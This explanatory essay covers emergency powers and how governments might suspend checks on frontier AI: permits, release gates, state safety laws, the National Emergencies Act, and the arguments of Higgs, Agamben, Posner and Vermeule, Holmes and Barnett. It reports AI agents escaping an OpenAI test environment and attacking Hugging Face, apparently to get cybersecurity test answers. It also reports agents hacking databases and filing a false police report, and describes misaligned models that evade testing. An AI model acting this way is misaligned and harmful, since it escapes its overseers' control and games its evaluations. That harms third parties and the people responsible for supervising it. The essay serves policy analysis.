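# Emergency powers and the suspension of checks on AI development

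## The checks on AI and how an emergency can suspend them

Emergency powers are legal powers that a government reserves for war, epidemic, disaster and other crises. They let officials do things that the law would normally forbid or slow, such as skipping a permit, directing what a private factory makes, or keeping a project out of public view. Almost every country has such powers, because a legislature cannot foresee every crisis or always meet in time to deal with one. The danger is that the officials who gain power from an emergency usually also decide whether there is one and when it ends.

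Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises the same problem, most sharply with frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Such a model faces several checks between its conception and its wide use. A check is a rule, body or procedure that can stop, delay or expose an AI project. Suspending a check means setting it aside, temporarily or indefinitely, on the grounds of an emergency or national security.

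### The checks on a frontier model

Training a frontier model requires a data center, which needs land, electricity and permission to build. Local governments rule on zoning, state and federal agencies issue air and water permits, and a utility has to agree to the grid connection. These bodies don't judge whether the model is safe, but they can delay a project for months or years. Permits therefore act as a check on AI development, though nobody designed them for that.

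Once the model exists, the developer's staff test it. A release gate is a test the model must pass, or an approval it must receive, before the company deploys it internally or releases it. At a typical gate, the company assesses whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a well-defended network and, if so, what safeguards are needed. The company sets the gate's requirements and can change them. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, points out that no law sets a substantive standard a frontier model must meet before release.

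The federal government has so far preferred to ask AI companies for cooperation rather than require it. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before they release it (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Another order and an accord with the industry followed on September 29. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

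Disclosure laws go further, since a company that ignores one can face a fine. California came first with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law requires developers to publish a framework for managing risks, issue transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It took effect on January 1, 2026, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to JD Supra's *California's New Regulations*. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach behind the law, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies get the power to verify their claims.

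The verifying half is weaker. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators gave up safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments also narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection.

New York's version is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish and follow risk frameworks and report safety incidents, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. The law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules under the Act. The last round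 of amendments softened the Act. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, it cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and limited the heaviest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same threshold as California's.

Illinois's frontier AI law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires such audits, and adds that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

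The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models. Every provider must publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce the serious risks they find and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the European Commission the power to fine providers from August 2026.

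Federal politicians are trying to override the American state laws even without an emergency. In 2025 Congress considered but failed to pass a ten-year ban on most state and local AI regulation. That December President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state laws for three years. If Congress passes such a law, a later president will have fewer checks to suspend in an emergency.

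Liability and the courts mostly act as checks after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped a test environment at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing models and data. OpenAI acknowledged the breach in August and said it was isolating its tests better and adding monitoring. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on November 16. According to Bonta, about 700 agents took part and the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

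The money at stake is small for a company of OpenAI's size: $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant, plus restitution and the surrender of any profits from the violations. The court orders that Bonta wants would affect OpenAI more, since they would require it to stop the practices.

Four days before Bonta's suit, a group of nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to halt further AI development, as LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported. Lawyers who spoke to the legal news service Law360 for *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubted that anyone can sue to prevent an AI disaster.

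Legislatures oversee the executive as well as writing laws. *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), the transcript of a House Oversight Committee hearing, records members and witnesses arguing over whether President Biden had the legal authority for parts of his October 2023 executive order on AI. A hearing puts the government's legal reasoning on the record if members know there is something to ask about, but it cannot stop the government's actions by itself.

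People often learn about AI incidents from the press. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the nonprofit plaintiffs rely on news reports for many incidents, including agents that tried to hack a university's digital library in New Mexico, got into an Australian government health database, and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

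### How a US emergency declaration works

An emergency statute lets the executive use extra powers after declaring or finding that an emergency exists. The central one in the United States, the National Emergencies Act of 1976, grants no emergency powers itself. A declaration under the Act activates dormant powers that Congress wrote into other laws over many decades. *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO, puts the number of these powers now available to a president at more than 130. The president must make the declaration formally and specify which statutes it activates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers*.

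President Trump declared an emergency over the high-voltage electricity grid on August 26, 2026, in the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026). The first statute he cited was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which covers unusual threats that come wholly or largely from abroad. Some emergency laws, such as the Stafford Act on disaster relief, have their own triggers and do not require a declaration under the National Emergencies Act of 1976.

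Congress passed the National Emergencies Act because emergencies were not ending. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) reports that in the early 1970s the Senate formed a committee to study the effects of ending the one emergency it knew to be in force, which President Truman had declared in 1950 against "communist imperialism". The committee found that four emergencies were in force, including one over a banking crisis and one over a postal strike.

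So the Act came with safeguards. An emergency would lapse after a year unless the president renewed it. Each chamber would meet every six months to consider ending it. Congress could also end it at any time by a concurrent resolution, which requires a majority in both chambers but no presidential signature. Representative Romano Mazzoli told the House that members were "consciously and deliberately forcing ourselves to come to grips periodically" with the problem.

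Congress mostly did not meet to consider ending national emergencies. A Senate committee reviewed President Carter's Iran emergency twice in 1979 and 1980. After that, the Congressional Research Service found no public record of Congress or its committees meeting to discuss ending an emergency until a member introduced a resolution in the Congress of 2005–2006. Emergencies also lapse each year unless renewed, but this is a light burden because a president can renew one with a notice.

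The Supreme Court removed the strongest safeguard in 1983, in a deportation case. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge had suspended his deportation. The House of Representatives then cancelled the suspension under a law that let a single chamber do so. In *Immigration and Naturalization Service v. Chadha*, the Court held this "legislative veto" unconstitutional because, when Congress changes people's legal rights, both chambers must pass the measure and the president must have the chance to sign or veto it. A concurrent resolution never goes to the president, so the emergency law had the same defect.

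In 1985 Congress replaced it with a joint resolution, which the president can veto, so Congress now needs two-thirds of each chamber to prevail over a president who disagrees. Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the change, argued that it made little practical difference because such a disagreement would produce a deadlock under either system. That is hard to accept, since a bare majority in both chambers was enough for Congress to prevail under the original Act.

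The Act has a fast track for resolutions to end an emergency, which gives a committee 15 days to report a resolution and the full chamber three more to vote. By February 2025, members had submitted 16 such resolutions, and one had become law. It ended the COVID-19 emergency in 2023. President Biden opposed it but signed it, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies*. President Trump vetoed two resolutions against the 2019 emergency on the southern border, and Congress failed to override either veto.

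Courts can still review whether a president has used an emergency power lawfully, and apart from the clause on habeas corpus (the right to challenge one's detention before a judge), the Constitution makes no allowance for suspending its provisions in an emergency. But a court rules on the case in front of it, often late, and does not ordinarily decide that a crisis is over. That could be a lasting difficulty with AI. Representative Nancy Mace, who chaired the 2024 hearing, said there that "if artificial intelligence is an emergency, it is not a temporary one". A flood ends when the water recedes, but it is hard to say what would mark the end of an AI emergency.

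### Six ways to suspend a check

Officials and legislators can set a check aside in at least six ways, and several of them need no declaration.

1. Waiving a rule. The rule stays in the books and officials stop applying it for a while, as when a government short of electricity lets a data center run its gas turbines beyond the limits in its air permit.
2. Compelling a company. President Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing private industry, to make AI developers notify the government of new systems and hand over test results.
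3. Exempting a use. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems that serve exclusively military, defense or national-security purposes.
4. Hiding a program. A government could train a model at a classified site and divide the work so that each person knows only a part of it, which would leave the press and most legislators unaware that the model exists.
5. Granting immunity. A legislature could bar lawsuits against a developer whose model causes harm while the government is using it to respond to a crisis.
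6. Legislating in haste. Soon after the Hugging Face attack, members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of dangerous AI systems, as reported in Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

Two of these examples would tighten control of AI. Biden's order gave the government information it had lacked, and the proposed shutdown bill would give it a new power. They are included because their methods can bypass a check whatever the purpose. A government that can compel a company to report its tests may try to compel it to skip them, and rushing even a good bill skips the hearings and amendments that would expose a bad one. The ordinary legislative timetable creates pressure to rush. Moses notes that a California bill ordinarily takes effect the following January, so anyone who wants results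 within six to twelve months needs a two-thirds vote for an urgency clause, a budget bill, an executive order or emergency powers.

The methods also differ in how easy they are to undo. A waiver is usually documented and often has an end date. An exemption applies with or without an emergency, so it does not lapse when one ends. Secrecy is probably the hardest to reverse, because the people who would object do not know that a check has been suspended.

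### Why this matters for misaligned AI

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. It may behave well in ordinary use, and no existing test reliably distinguishes it from an aligned one. Its flaws are therefore most likely to surface when someone has the authority and time to look for them, such as a tester who can hold back a release or an investigator who can demand records. The Hugging Face attack is a modest example. The platform's investigation indicated that the agents were seeking the answers to a cybersecurity test, and the nonprofits allege that OpenAI did not discover the escape until days later. Bonta's office announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month. According to the office, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, and had told the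 public about 27 of them. If those figures hold up in court, most of the known failures came to light because a state had a law to enforce and a few weeks to ask questions. If the tests had been part of a classified program, Bonta's office might never have known to ask.

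## The view that suspended checks rarely come back

Many critics of emergency power expect a suspended check to come back late, weakened or not at all. They draw mostly on the history of wars and depressions. The economic historian Robert Higgs gave their argument its standard form in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of how the American government grew.

### Higgs's ratchet

Higgs found that government power jumps in a crisis and then falls only part of the way back, a pattern that economists call the ratchet effect. Agencies close and budgets shrink after the crisis. But because government was already growing in normal years, Higgs compares its remaining power with the level the earlier trend would have reached, and finds that it stays higher. He defines power more by the range of decisions a government makes for people than by the size of its budget. He is therefore more concerned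 when a government drafts soldiers than when it hires them at market wages, because hiring makes the government bigger but a draft gives it a new kind of authority.

The process begins when citizens demand more immediate action and tolerate less debate, because few people outside the government can judge the options during a crisis and consulting them takes time. Officials are then freer than usual to follow their own preferences.

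Officials then acquire new powers, and Higgs argues that these tend to be powers to command because commands hide much of a policy's burden. Citizens can see what they pay in tax, but nobody gets a bill for a draft, a price ceiling or a rule that gives the army first claim on aluminum. The burden of setting aside a safety test for an AI model would be even harder to see, since it is a higher chance of an accident that may never happen.

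Higgs thinks governments don't shrink all the way back after a crisis partly because new powers need agencies to run them, and an agency soon has staff, clients and friendly legislators who would lose something if it closed. Many scholars give only this reason, but Higgs adds that courts, legislators and voters also change their minds about what a government may do. People who live through emergency controls notice that the worst predictions were wrong and that elections still took place. Officials get better at running the controls, and some businesses do well under them. By the end of the crisis, many people have learned to live with what they first accepted as a temporary evil. The government therefore keeps some of its new powers, and the public is already used to such controls when the next crisis begins.

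One of Higgs's examples is gold. In 1917 the Trading with the Enemy Act gave President Wilson power over dealings in gold and foreign currency, and he restricted gold exports. The law stayed in force after the war, and President Roosevelt used it in March 1933 to close the banks, the first of several steps that took the country off the gold standard. Higgs suspects that the wartime restrictions had made politicians more willing to accept this, though he offers the idea as a hypothesis for historians to test in the archives.

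His theory is about powers that governments gain, so applying it to checks that they suspend takes some care. Gaining a power often means weakening a check, as when a president gains the authority to waive a safety test. But a government could also come out of an AI emergency with a lasting power to inspect models, and then the ratchet would have added a check.

### Agamben and the permanent exception

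In Higgs's account crises end, but the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben, in *State of Exception* (2003), doubts that modern ones do. A state of exception is a period in which a government suspends the law to protect it. The German jurist Carl Schmitt defended the practice in the 1920s, arguing that a temporary suspension allows the law to apply again later. Agamben replies that this argument fails once the suspension stops being temporary, which he says has already happened. He writes that the exception increasingly looks like "the dominant paradigm of government in contemporary politics".

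Agamben's extreme example is Nazi Germany. A decree of February 28, 1933 suspended the constitution's protections of individual liberty. Hitler's government never revoked the decree or formally repealed the constitution, so the whole Third Reich was legally a twelve-year state of emergency. His recent example is President George W. Bush's order of November 13, 2001, which authorized indefinite detention and military trials of non-citizens suspected of terrorism. He adds that a government can create a state of emergency without formally declaring one.

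This is probably overstated as an account of all modern government, and it is certainly hard to test. In 2008 the Supreme Court gave the detainees at Guantánamo Bay the right to challenge their detention, which is hard to reconcile with the law being permanently suspended. The narrower claim, that emergency measures become routine, has better support. Elizabeth Goitein gave the Senate an example in *Restoring Congressional Oversight Over Emergency Powers* (2024). In 2015 President Obama declared that Venezuela posed an "unusual and extraordinary threat", because the law requires a president to use those words before imposing sanctions. After Venezuela's president protested, Obama's deputy national security adviser, Ben Rhodes, explained that Venezuela was no threat and that officials "just have a framework for how we formalize these executive orders".

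### Who holds the view today

Goitein runs the national-security program at the Brennan Center for Justice, a liberal law and policy institute. By her count in May 2024, presidents had declared 79 national emergencies in 46 years, and 43 were still in force. Presidents have also used old emergencies for new purposes. Bush used the emergency he declared after the September 11, 2001, attacks to call up reservists for the Iraq War, and in 2017 President Trump used it to deal with a chronic shortage of Air Force pilots.

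Her figures also provide the best evidence against a simple version of the view. Seventy-two of the 79 declarations were mainly about foreign sanctions. Presidents revoked most of the other emergencies or let them expire once the threat had passed, and they had left nearly 70% of the powers available to them unused. Gene Healy (2024), of the libertarian Cato Institute, told the same hearing that presidents' self-restraint was the only protection left.

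A year later that restraint looked weaker. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) describes how the parties learned from each other. In 2019 Trump became the first president to declare a national emergency under the 1976 Act expressly to get around Congress, which had refused to fund his border wall. In 2022 President Biden tried to use emergency powers to cancel student debts after Congress failed to act, and the Supreme Court blocked him. Trump then declared nine emergencies in the first eight months of his second term, compared with Biden's 11 in four years. Lawfare, a legal-affairs site, found that Trump was on pace to issue six and a half times this century's average number of emergency orders per presidential term, excluding sanctions. This fits Higgs's point about changed beliefs, but a surge under one president could still subside under the next.

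Conservatives and libertarians hold much the same view. Michael McConnell, a former federal judge, argues in City Journal's *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five* (2026) that executive power has only expanded since 2001. *New Brennan Center Report on Curbing Executive Power* (2026), by the libertarian law professor Ilya Somin, endorses many of the reforms proposed in Weiser's *Seven Solutions to Rein In Abuses of Executive Power* (2026), which the Brennan Center published in October.

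The same month, Cato published Colin Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026), an essay on how a power can grow without any new declaration. Grabow argues that administrations of both parties have turned a tool for wartime mobilization into a general means of subsidizing favored industries, through an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* explains that the legal definition now includes energy production. Presidents have also stretched the Act beyond defense, as when Biden used it in 2022 to give baby formula makers priority for ingredients.

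Some of these critics have turned to AI, where they fear too much government control of developers rather than the loss of safety checks. In *Fabricating an artificial emergency isn't intelligent* (2023), published in The Hill, Thomas Kimbrell and James Czerniawski of the free-market Americans for Prosperity groups attacked Biden's 2023 order on AI. They wrote that treating AI as an emergency "fabricates a never-ending crisis" and hands the president powers over the economy that belong to Congress. In another Cato essay, *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (2026), Kevin Frazier worries that fear of an AI catastrophe will make officials comfortable with emergency powers before any emergency has happened. People who worry about misaligned AI can accept these critics' account of how emergency power grows and still want more government control of AI developers.

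### Why the loss could be permanent with AI

Higgs and the Brennan Center describe losses that a determined legislature could reverse. A government that restores a suspended law on AI might find that the law no longer works. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) asks whether governments that come to see AI development as too dangerous will still be able to restrain it. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors a halt to frontier AI development.

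Barnett uses a specific plan to assess the danger. Governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power and move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers. They would also track new chips, restrict research that undermines the limit, and verify one another's compliance. Barnett identifies 15 pathways by which the plan could become harder or impossible to carry out, and sorts them into four groups.

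The first group concerns hardware. Smugglers and ordinary sellers could spread chips so widely that nobody could find enough of them, and governments might refuse to let inspectors into military data centers.

The limit on training could become less effective because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing power. Estimates of the saving range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the low end, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years. At the high end, it would take fewer than 30, so monitoring large data centers would achieve little.

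Barnett's third group concerns the models themselves. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a handful can run it. A trained model is made up of numbers called weights, and for the top openly available models these take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Even if a developer deleted a dangerous model, nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone. If the developer had published the weights, stopping people from using them could be effectively impossible.

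The remaining group of pathways is political. The economy and the armed forces may come to depend on AI, companies may lobby against restraint, and states may refuse inspections or fail to punish violations. Barnett rates each pathway by how hard it would be to undo.

| Barnett's rating | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new AI paradigms and gains from running models for longer; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of one; release of models that can survive without human help |
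| Difficult | Untracked existing chips; untracked chip production; training spread across many small clusters; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Evasion of chip monitoring; AI companies' influence; refusal of international verification; weak deterrence and enforcement |

Most of the failures Barnett calls reversible are political, so he is more hopeful than Higgs about institutions. He is pessimistic about knowledge and software, which people can copy and can't easily take back.

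Barnett thinks nobody can predict the point of no return, after which restraint is no longer feasible. No one knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and no one knows what a model will be able to do until a company has trained it, so governments may recognize that point only after passing it. He therefore wants them to act early by tracking chips and requiring developers to report capabilities and incidents.

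Barnett doesn't discuss emergency powers, but the argument applies to them fairly directly. Suppose a government at war waives a release gate for eighteen months, and the legislature restores it on the day the war ends. If a developer published a model's weights in the meantime, or a foreign spy copied them, the restored gate applies only to later models. War also makes the damage harder to repair. Barnett expects a conflict between the United States and China to rule out talks on mutual restraint and to push both sides to build more capable systems.

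The argument applies to some checks more than others. Barnett says his analysis matters less for governance that relies on legal liability or on companies reporting under their own safety frameworks. A court can hear a claim for damages after an emergency, and a company can resume publishing its reports. Permits are a mixed case because a large data center is hard to remove once built, but it is also easy to find, and Barnett counts the concentration of chips in a few large sites as an advantage. Algorithmic progress continues with or without an emergency. The argument is strongest for release gates and security rules that keep weights from leaking.

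### Controls that did end

Many emergency controls have ended. The US Office of Censorship closed within months of Japan's surrender in 1945. Food rationing was over by 1947, and most price controls ended earlier. The Korean War brought new controls, and Congress again let many of them lapse. The original Defense Production Act allowed the president to set wages and prices and to ration consumer goods, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that Congress has not renewed all of those powers. Congress was already limiting the Act during the war, according to Bell's *Defense Production Act 1950-2020*.

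Critics of Higgs also point out that some governments grew without going to war. In a discussion on the blog Econlib (2014), the economist Tyler Cowen's example was Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars but built a large state. One commenter replied that Swedish data still show the shock of both wars.

Holders of the view reply that the legal authority and the habit of using it outlasted the controls. The Defense Production Act stayed in force after its price controls ended and became what Taxpayers for Common Sense calls a "continually reauthorized framework". The Iran emergencies are an even clearer case. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* records that in January 1981, as the hostage crisis ended, President Carter revoked the prohibitions he had imposed under a 1980 emergency order but left the emergency in effect. The original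 Iran emergency, declared in 1979, was still in force in June 2026.

The reply is convincing about presidents' powers but much less so about daily life, since sugar rationing did end. The right precedent for AI depends on who would press for a check to return. Politicians had good reason to end rationing because it annoyed every household. Almost nobody is annoyed by a waived safety test, and the companies that benefit from the waiver are rich and well organized. By Higgs's own logic about hidden costs, suspended AI checks would resemble the sanctions emergencies more than rationing.

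Some law or habit nearly always outlives a crisis, so the view needs a test that it could fail. Higgs's version would be wrong if governments regularly gave up enough emergency power to return their authority to its pre-crisis trend, even when an agency or an industry wanted to keep that power. It would also be weaker if courts stopped officials from reusing old powers in new crises, and there is already some evidence of this. In August 2025 a federal appeals court held that a sanctions law did not authorize Trump's worldwide tariffs, and a paper on the law blog Notice & Comment defends a wider line of recent cases that read emergency statutes narrowly. Refuting Barnett's argument would take a technical solution, such as a reliable way to prove that every copy of a model is gone, or, failing that, a government that withdrew a widely used model after an emergency and kept it out of use.

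## The view that speed matters more than scrutiny in a crisis

Higgs and Goitein focus on the harm a government can do when it sets a check aside. Other scholars argue that keeping the check in place can also get people killed, if a legislature debates a threat for a month or a court blocks the response to it. The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defend this view in *Terror in the Balance* (2007), a book about the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. In a blog post with the same title, Vermeule (2007) called the position executive unilateralism and said that only a few other legal academics defended it.

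### Posner and Vermeule's two theses

Posner and Vermeule's tradeoff thesis holds that people want both liberty and security and that, past a certain point, more of one means less of the other. Vermeule (2014), in *Security and Liberty*, describes this as a frontier. A government whose policy falls below the frontier can change it and gain both liberty and security, but once it reaches the frontier, any gain in security reduces liberty. The thesis is hard to deny in this form, but its implications depend on how close a government is to the frontier. According to Aziz Huq, who reviewed the book for the Brennan Center, Posner and Vermeule doubt that American policy has much room left to improve both at once.

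The deference thesis says that in an emergency, legislatures and courts should defer to the executive more than they normally would, because the executive has a chain of command, trained forces and secret intelligence, and can act within hours. Posner (2013) argues in *Deference to the Executive in the United States After September 11* that Congress can't hold hearings and debate policy in the middle of an attack, so it either does nothing or votes on a bill its members haven't read, as he says happened with the bank rescue of 2008. He argues that a court can enforce rules made for normal times, which may block the right response, or judge for itself whether the government has struck a fair balance, which requires intelligence that officials won't hand over for fear of leaks.

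Posner and Vermeule accept that executives make mistakes, but think that a crisis makes courts perform worse without making executive mistakes more likely. They argue similarly about voters in *Emergencies and Democratic Failure*, where they say that democracy is no more likely to fail in an emergency than at other times. Huq questions whether a model that assumes such rational actors describes real governments.

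They also reject the ratchet as a reason for judges to step in, though they agree with much of it. *Online Symposium* (2007) says that the emergency "in the broad sense" never ends. They argued that terrorists can reach the United States more easily than before and kill more people when they do, so the danger is lasting and the presidency should stay stronger in response. Higgs would recognize this pattern and object to it. They also predicted that a President Clinton or Obama would keep all of the Bush administration's methods, including coercive interrogation. They were partly right. Obama kept much of the surveillance and never closed Guantánamo, but he banned coercive interrogation two days after taking office.

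### How they differ from Schmitt

Carl Schmitt, who would join the Nazi Party in 1933, opened *Political Theology* (1922) by defining the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception. He argued that no law can list in advance what will count as an extreme emergency or what it will take to end one. Somebody therefore has to decide outside the rules, and in his view that person holds the real power in the state.

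Posner and Vermeule share Schmitt's premise that rules written for normal times fail in a crisis. But they justify deference to the executive by weighing its benefits against its harms, so for them it comes in degrees, and other institutions can withdraw it when it no longer does more good than harm. Posner says that nobody thinks the executive should be completely unconstrained. Schmitt's sovereign, by contrast, doesn't have to show that the decision produced better results than a court would have. Posner and Vermeule later moved somewhat closer to Schmitt. A hostile Mises Institute review of their book *The Executive Unbound* complains that they think the separation of powers has failed to limit government and are glad of it.

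D. A. Jeremy Telman, a commenter on the symposium, asked why Americans should import the kind of emergency clause that proved fatal to Germany's Weimar Republic. The book answers that Weimar was a new and shaky democracy, so its collapse is weak evidence about established ones. That is fair, but a democracy is established largely because of its courts, legislature and press, and under the theory the courts and legislature should defer to the executive in a crisis.

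### The argument applied to AI

The AI version replaces the terrorists with a rival state. If China might soon build an AI system that gives it a decisive military advantage, a safety review that delays an American model by six months carries a catastrophic risk of its own, because the United States might never catch up. The legislators who required the review by law in peacetime may not have considered that risk.

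Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument famous in June 2024 with *Situational Awareness*, a self-published 165-page essay series. He called it "strikingly plausible" that companies would reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence, by 2027. He expected superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to follow and decide the contest between democracies and dictatorships. In a summary published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), he wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He argued that no startup could handle this and predicted that the government would run some form of AGI project from a secure facility by 2027 or 2028. He also wanted tighter security at the labs, warning that they would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months (Axios, 2024).

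Aschenbrenner took the risk of misaligned AI seriously. He argued for a large American lead partly because it would give developers time to slow down and get safety right at the critical moment. This is probably the best argument for speed to offer people who worry about misalignment. But it works only if the leader does slow down, and a government that has spent years warning about a close rival will find that hard.

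In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal. MeriTalk reported that the first of the 32 recommendations in its report was for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Washington Times (2024) explained that the model was the secret wartime project that built the first nuclear bomb. The Commission also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies the highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act, so that suppliers would fill those orders first. It stressed partnerships with private companies but gave no specific plan for investment.

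Officials in the second Trump administration adopted much of this language. Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. That November, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy program that uses AI to speed up science, and compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. In a January 2026 strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment".

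Policy has changed less than the rhetoric. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) compared Aschenbrenner's essays with events up to May 21, 2026. Most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts Dubach examined had come true, gained support or were on course, but most of the political proposals had made no progress. The labs had not merged, Congress had not spent trillions, the democracies had not formed a coalition, and export controls had loosened. The government had not used the Defense Production Act for an AGI project, though in February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic in a dispute over military uses. Dubach calls this verdict provisional because some deadlines fall in 2028 or later. Since writing the essays, Aschenbrenner has founded an investment firm focused on AGI, which gives him a financial stake in the forecasts.

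The Commission's proposal has had little more success. The Genesis Mission borrows the historical comparison, but its purpose is scientific research, and Trump created it by executive order. Congress's defense bill for 2026 told the Pentagon to form a steering committee on AGI, which is much less than a crash program. Trump's June 2026 order asked companies for up to a month to assess their models before release. An administration that believed every week could decide the race is unlikely to have made that request.

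### Holmes and the emergency room

Stephen Holmes, a law professor at New York University, replied to the deference thesis in *In Case of Emergency* (2009) with a story about his daughter, who was in a coma after a fall. Two nurses rushed in to give her a transfusion. One read the blood type from the bag and the other from her chart. Then they swapped and read both again. They knew that delay could kill her, but also that people in a hurry pick up the wrong bag.

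Holmes concludes that urgency is a reason to follow rules. People under pressure freeze, panic or fix on one danger and miss another, and a team can rehearse a rule but not a leader's discretion. His best evidence, given in a footnote, is that bloodstream infections in Michigan's intensive care units fell by two-thirds within three months of adopting a five-step checklist. He adds there that a federal office then outlawed the checklist because it violated patients' right to informed consent. Holmes accepts that a badly designed rule can get in the way of a good one.

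He also thinks that defenders of deference confuse urgent threats with new ones. A house fire is urgent but familiar, so firefighters follow a drill. Nuclear terrorism was new in 2001 but would last for decades, so officials had time to consult people and revise plans. Nobody could write a drill for it, but officials could still follow rules for making decisions, such as the surgeon's rule of getting a second opinion before a major operation.

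Holmes's other main objection is that most hard choices in the war on terror traded one kind of security for another, rather than liberty for security. For example, when the CIA sent most of its Arabic speakers to Iraq, it had fewer to look for terrorists elsewhere.

The objection applies even more strongly to AI, because skipping a safety test reduces one danger and increases another. Suppose skipping the test lowers the chance that a rival wins decisively by *p* and raises the chance of a catastrophe from a misaligned model by *q*. If the two outcomes are equally bad, skipping the test makes sense only when *p* is larger than *q*, so anyone who argues from the race alone has to estimate *q* as well. If the test takes a month, *p* might be large when the two countries are level, but it would be tiny if one were a year ahead. The size of *q* depends on how often the test catches something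 serious that developers would otherwise miss.

Posner and Vermeule could reply that somebody still has to weigh the two risks, and that the executive is best placed to do it. Holmes calls this kind of reasoning a non sequitur. Even if the executive acting alone does better than a court acting alone, it may do worse than an executive that has to explain itself to a court. His main example is the invasion of Iraq. He says no historian had found a serious debate about its pros and cons, even inside the executive. But Congress voted for that war, which makes the example awkward. Holmes answers that officials had misled some of its key members, but the episode still shows that a formal check can take place without catching any errors.

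In a 2013 essay replying to Holmes, Posner argues that rules suit situations that recur, because experience shows which rules work, and that nothing like September 11 had happened before. Even doctors drop protocols that make no sense in the circumstances, such as washing hands when the tap water is tainted. Hospitals can also make their rules public because patients don't try to exploit them, whereas terrorists would. Posner adds that the Bush administration did use protocols, and quotes a Justice Department memo specifying how many seconds an interrogator could pour water over a prisoner's face. That example hurts his case, because the memo was precise but restrained very little, since the branch that wanted to use the technique also wrote the rules for it.

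By Posner's own standard, most release gates should stay in place during a race. Developers release frontier models several times a year and test each one for many of the same dangers, so the situation recurs. They may need to keep the test questions secret, but they don't need to hide the requirement to pass. Deference makes more sense after a real surprise, such as an overnight attack on the power grid by a kind of AI that nobody had planned for, though even then it should fade. Posner concedes that a second al Qaeda attack would have justified less deference than the first, because the government knew more by then. The AI race has been public since at least 2024, so legislators have had time to decide which tests they would keep in a crisis.

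### Who decides that there is an emergency?

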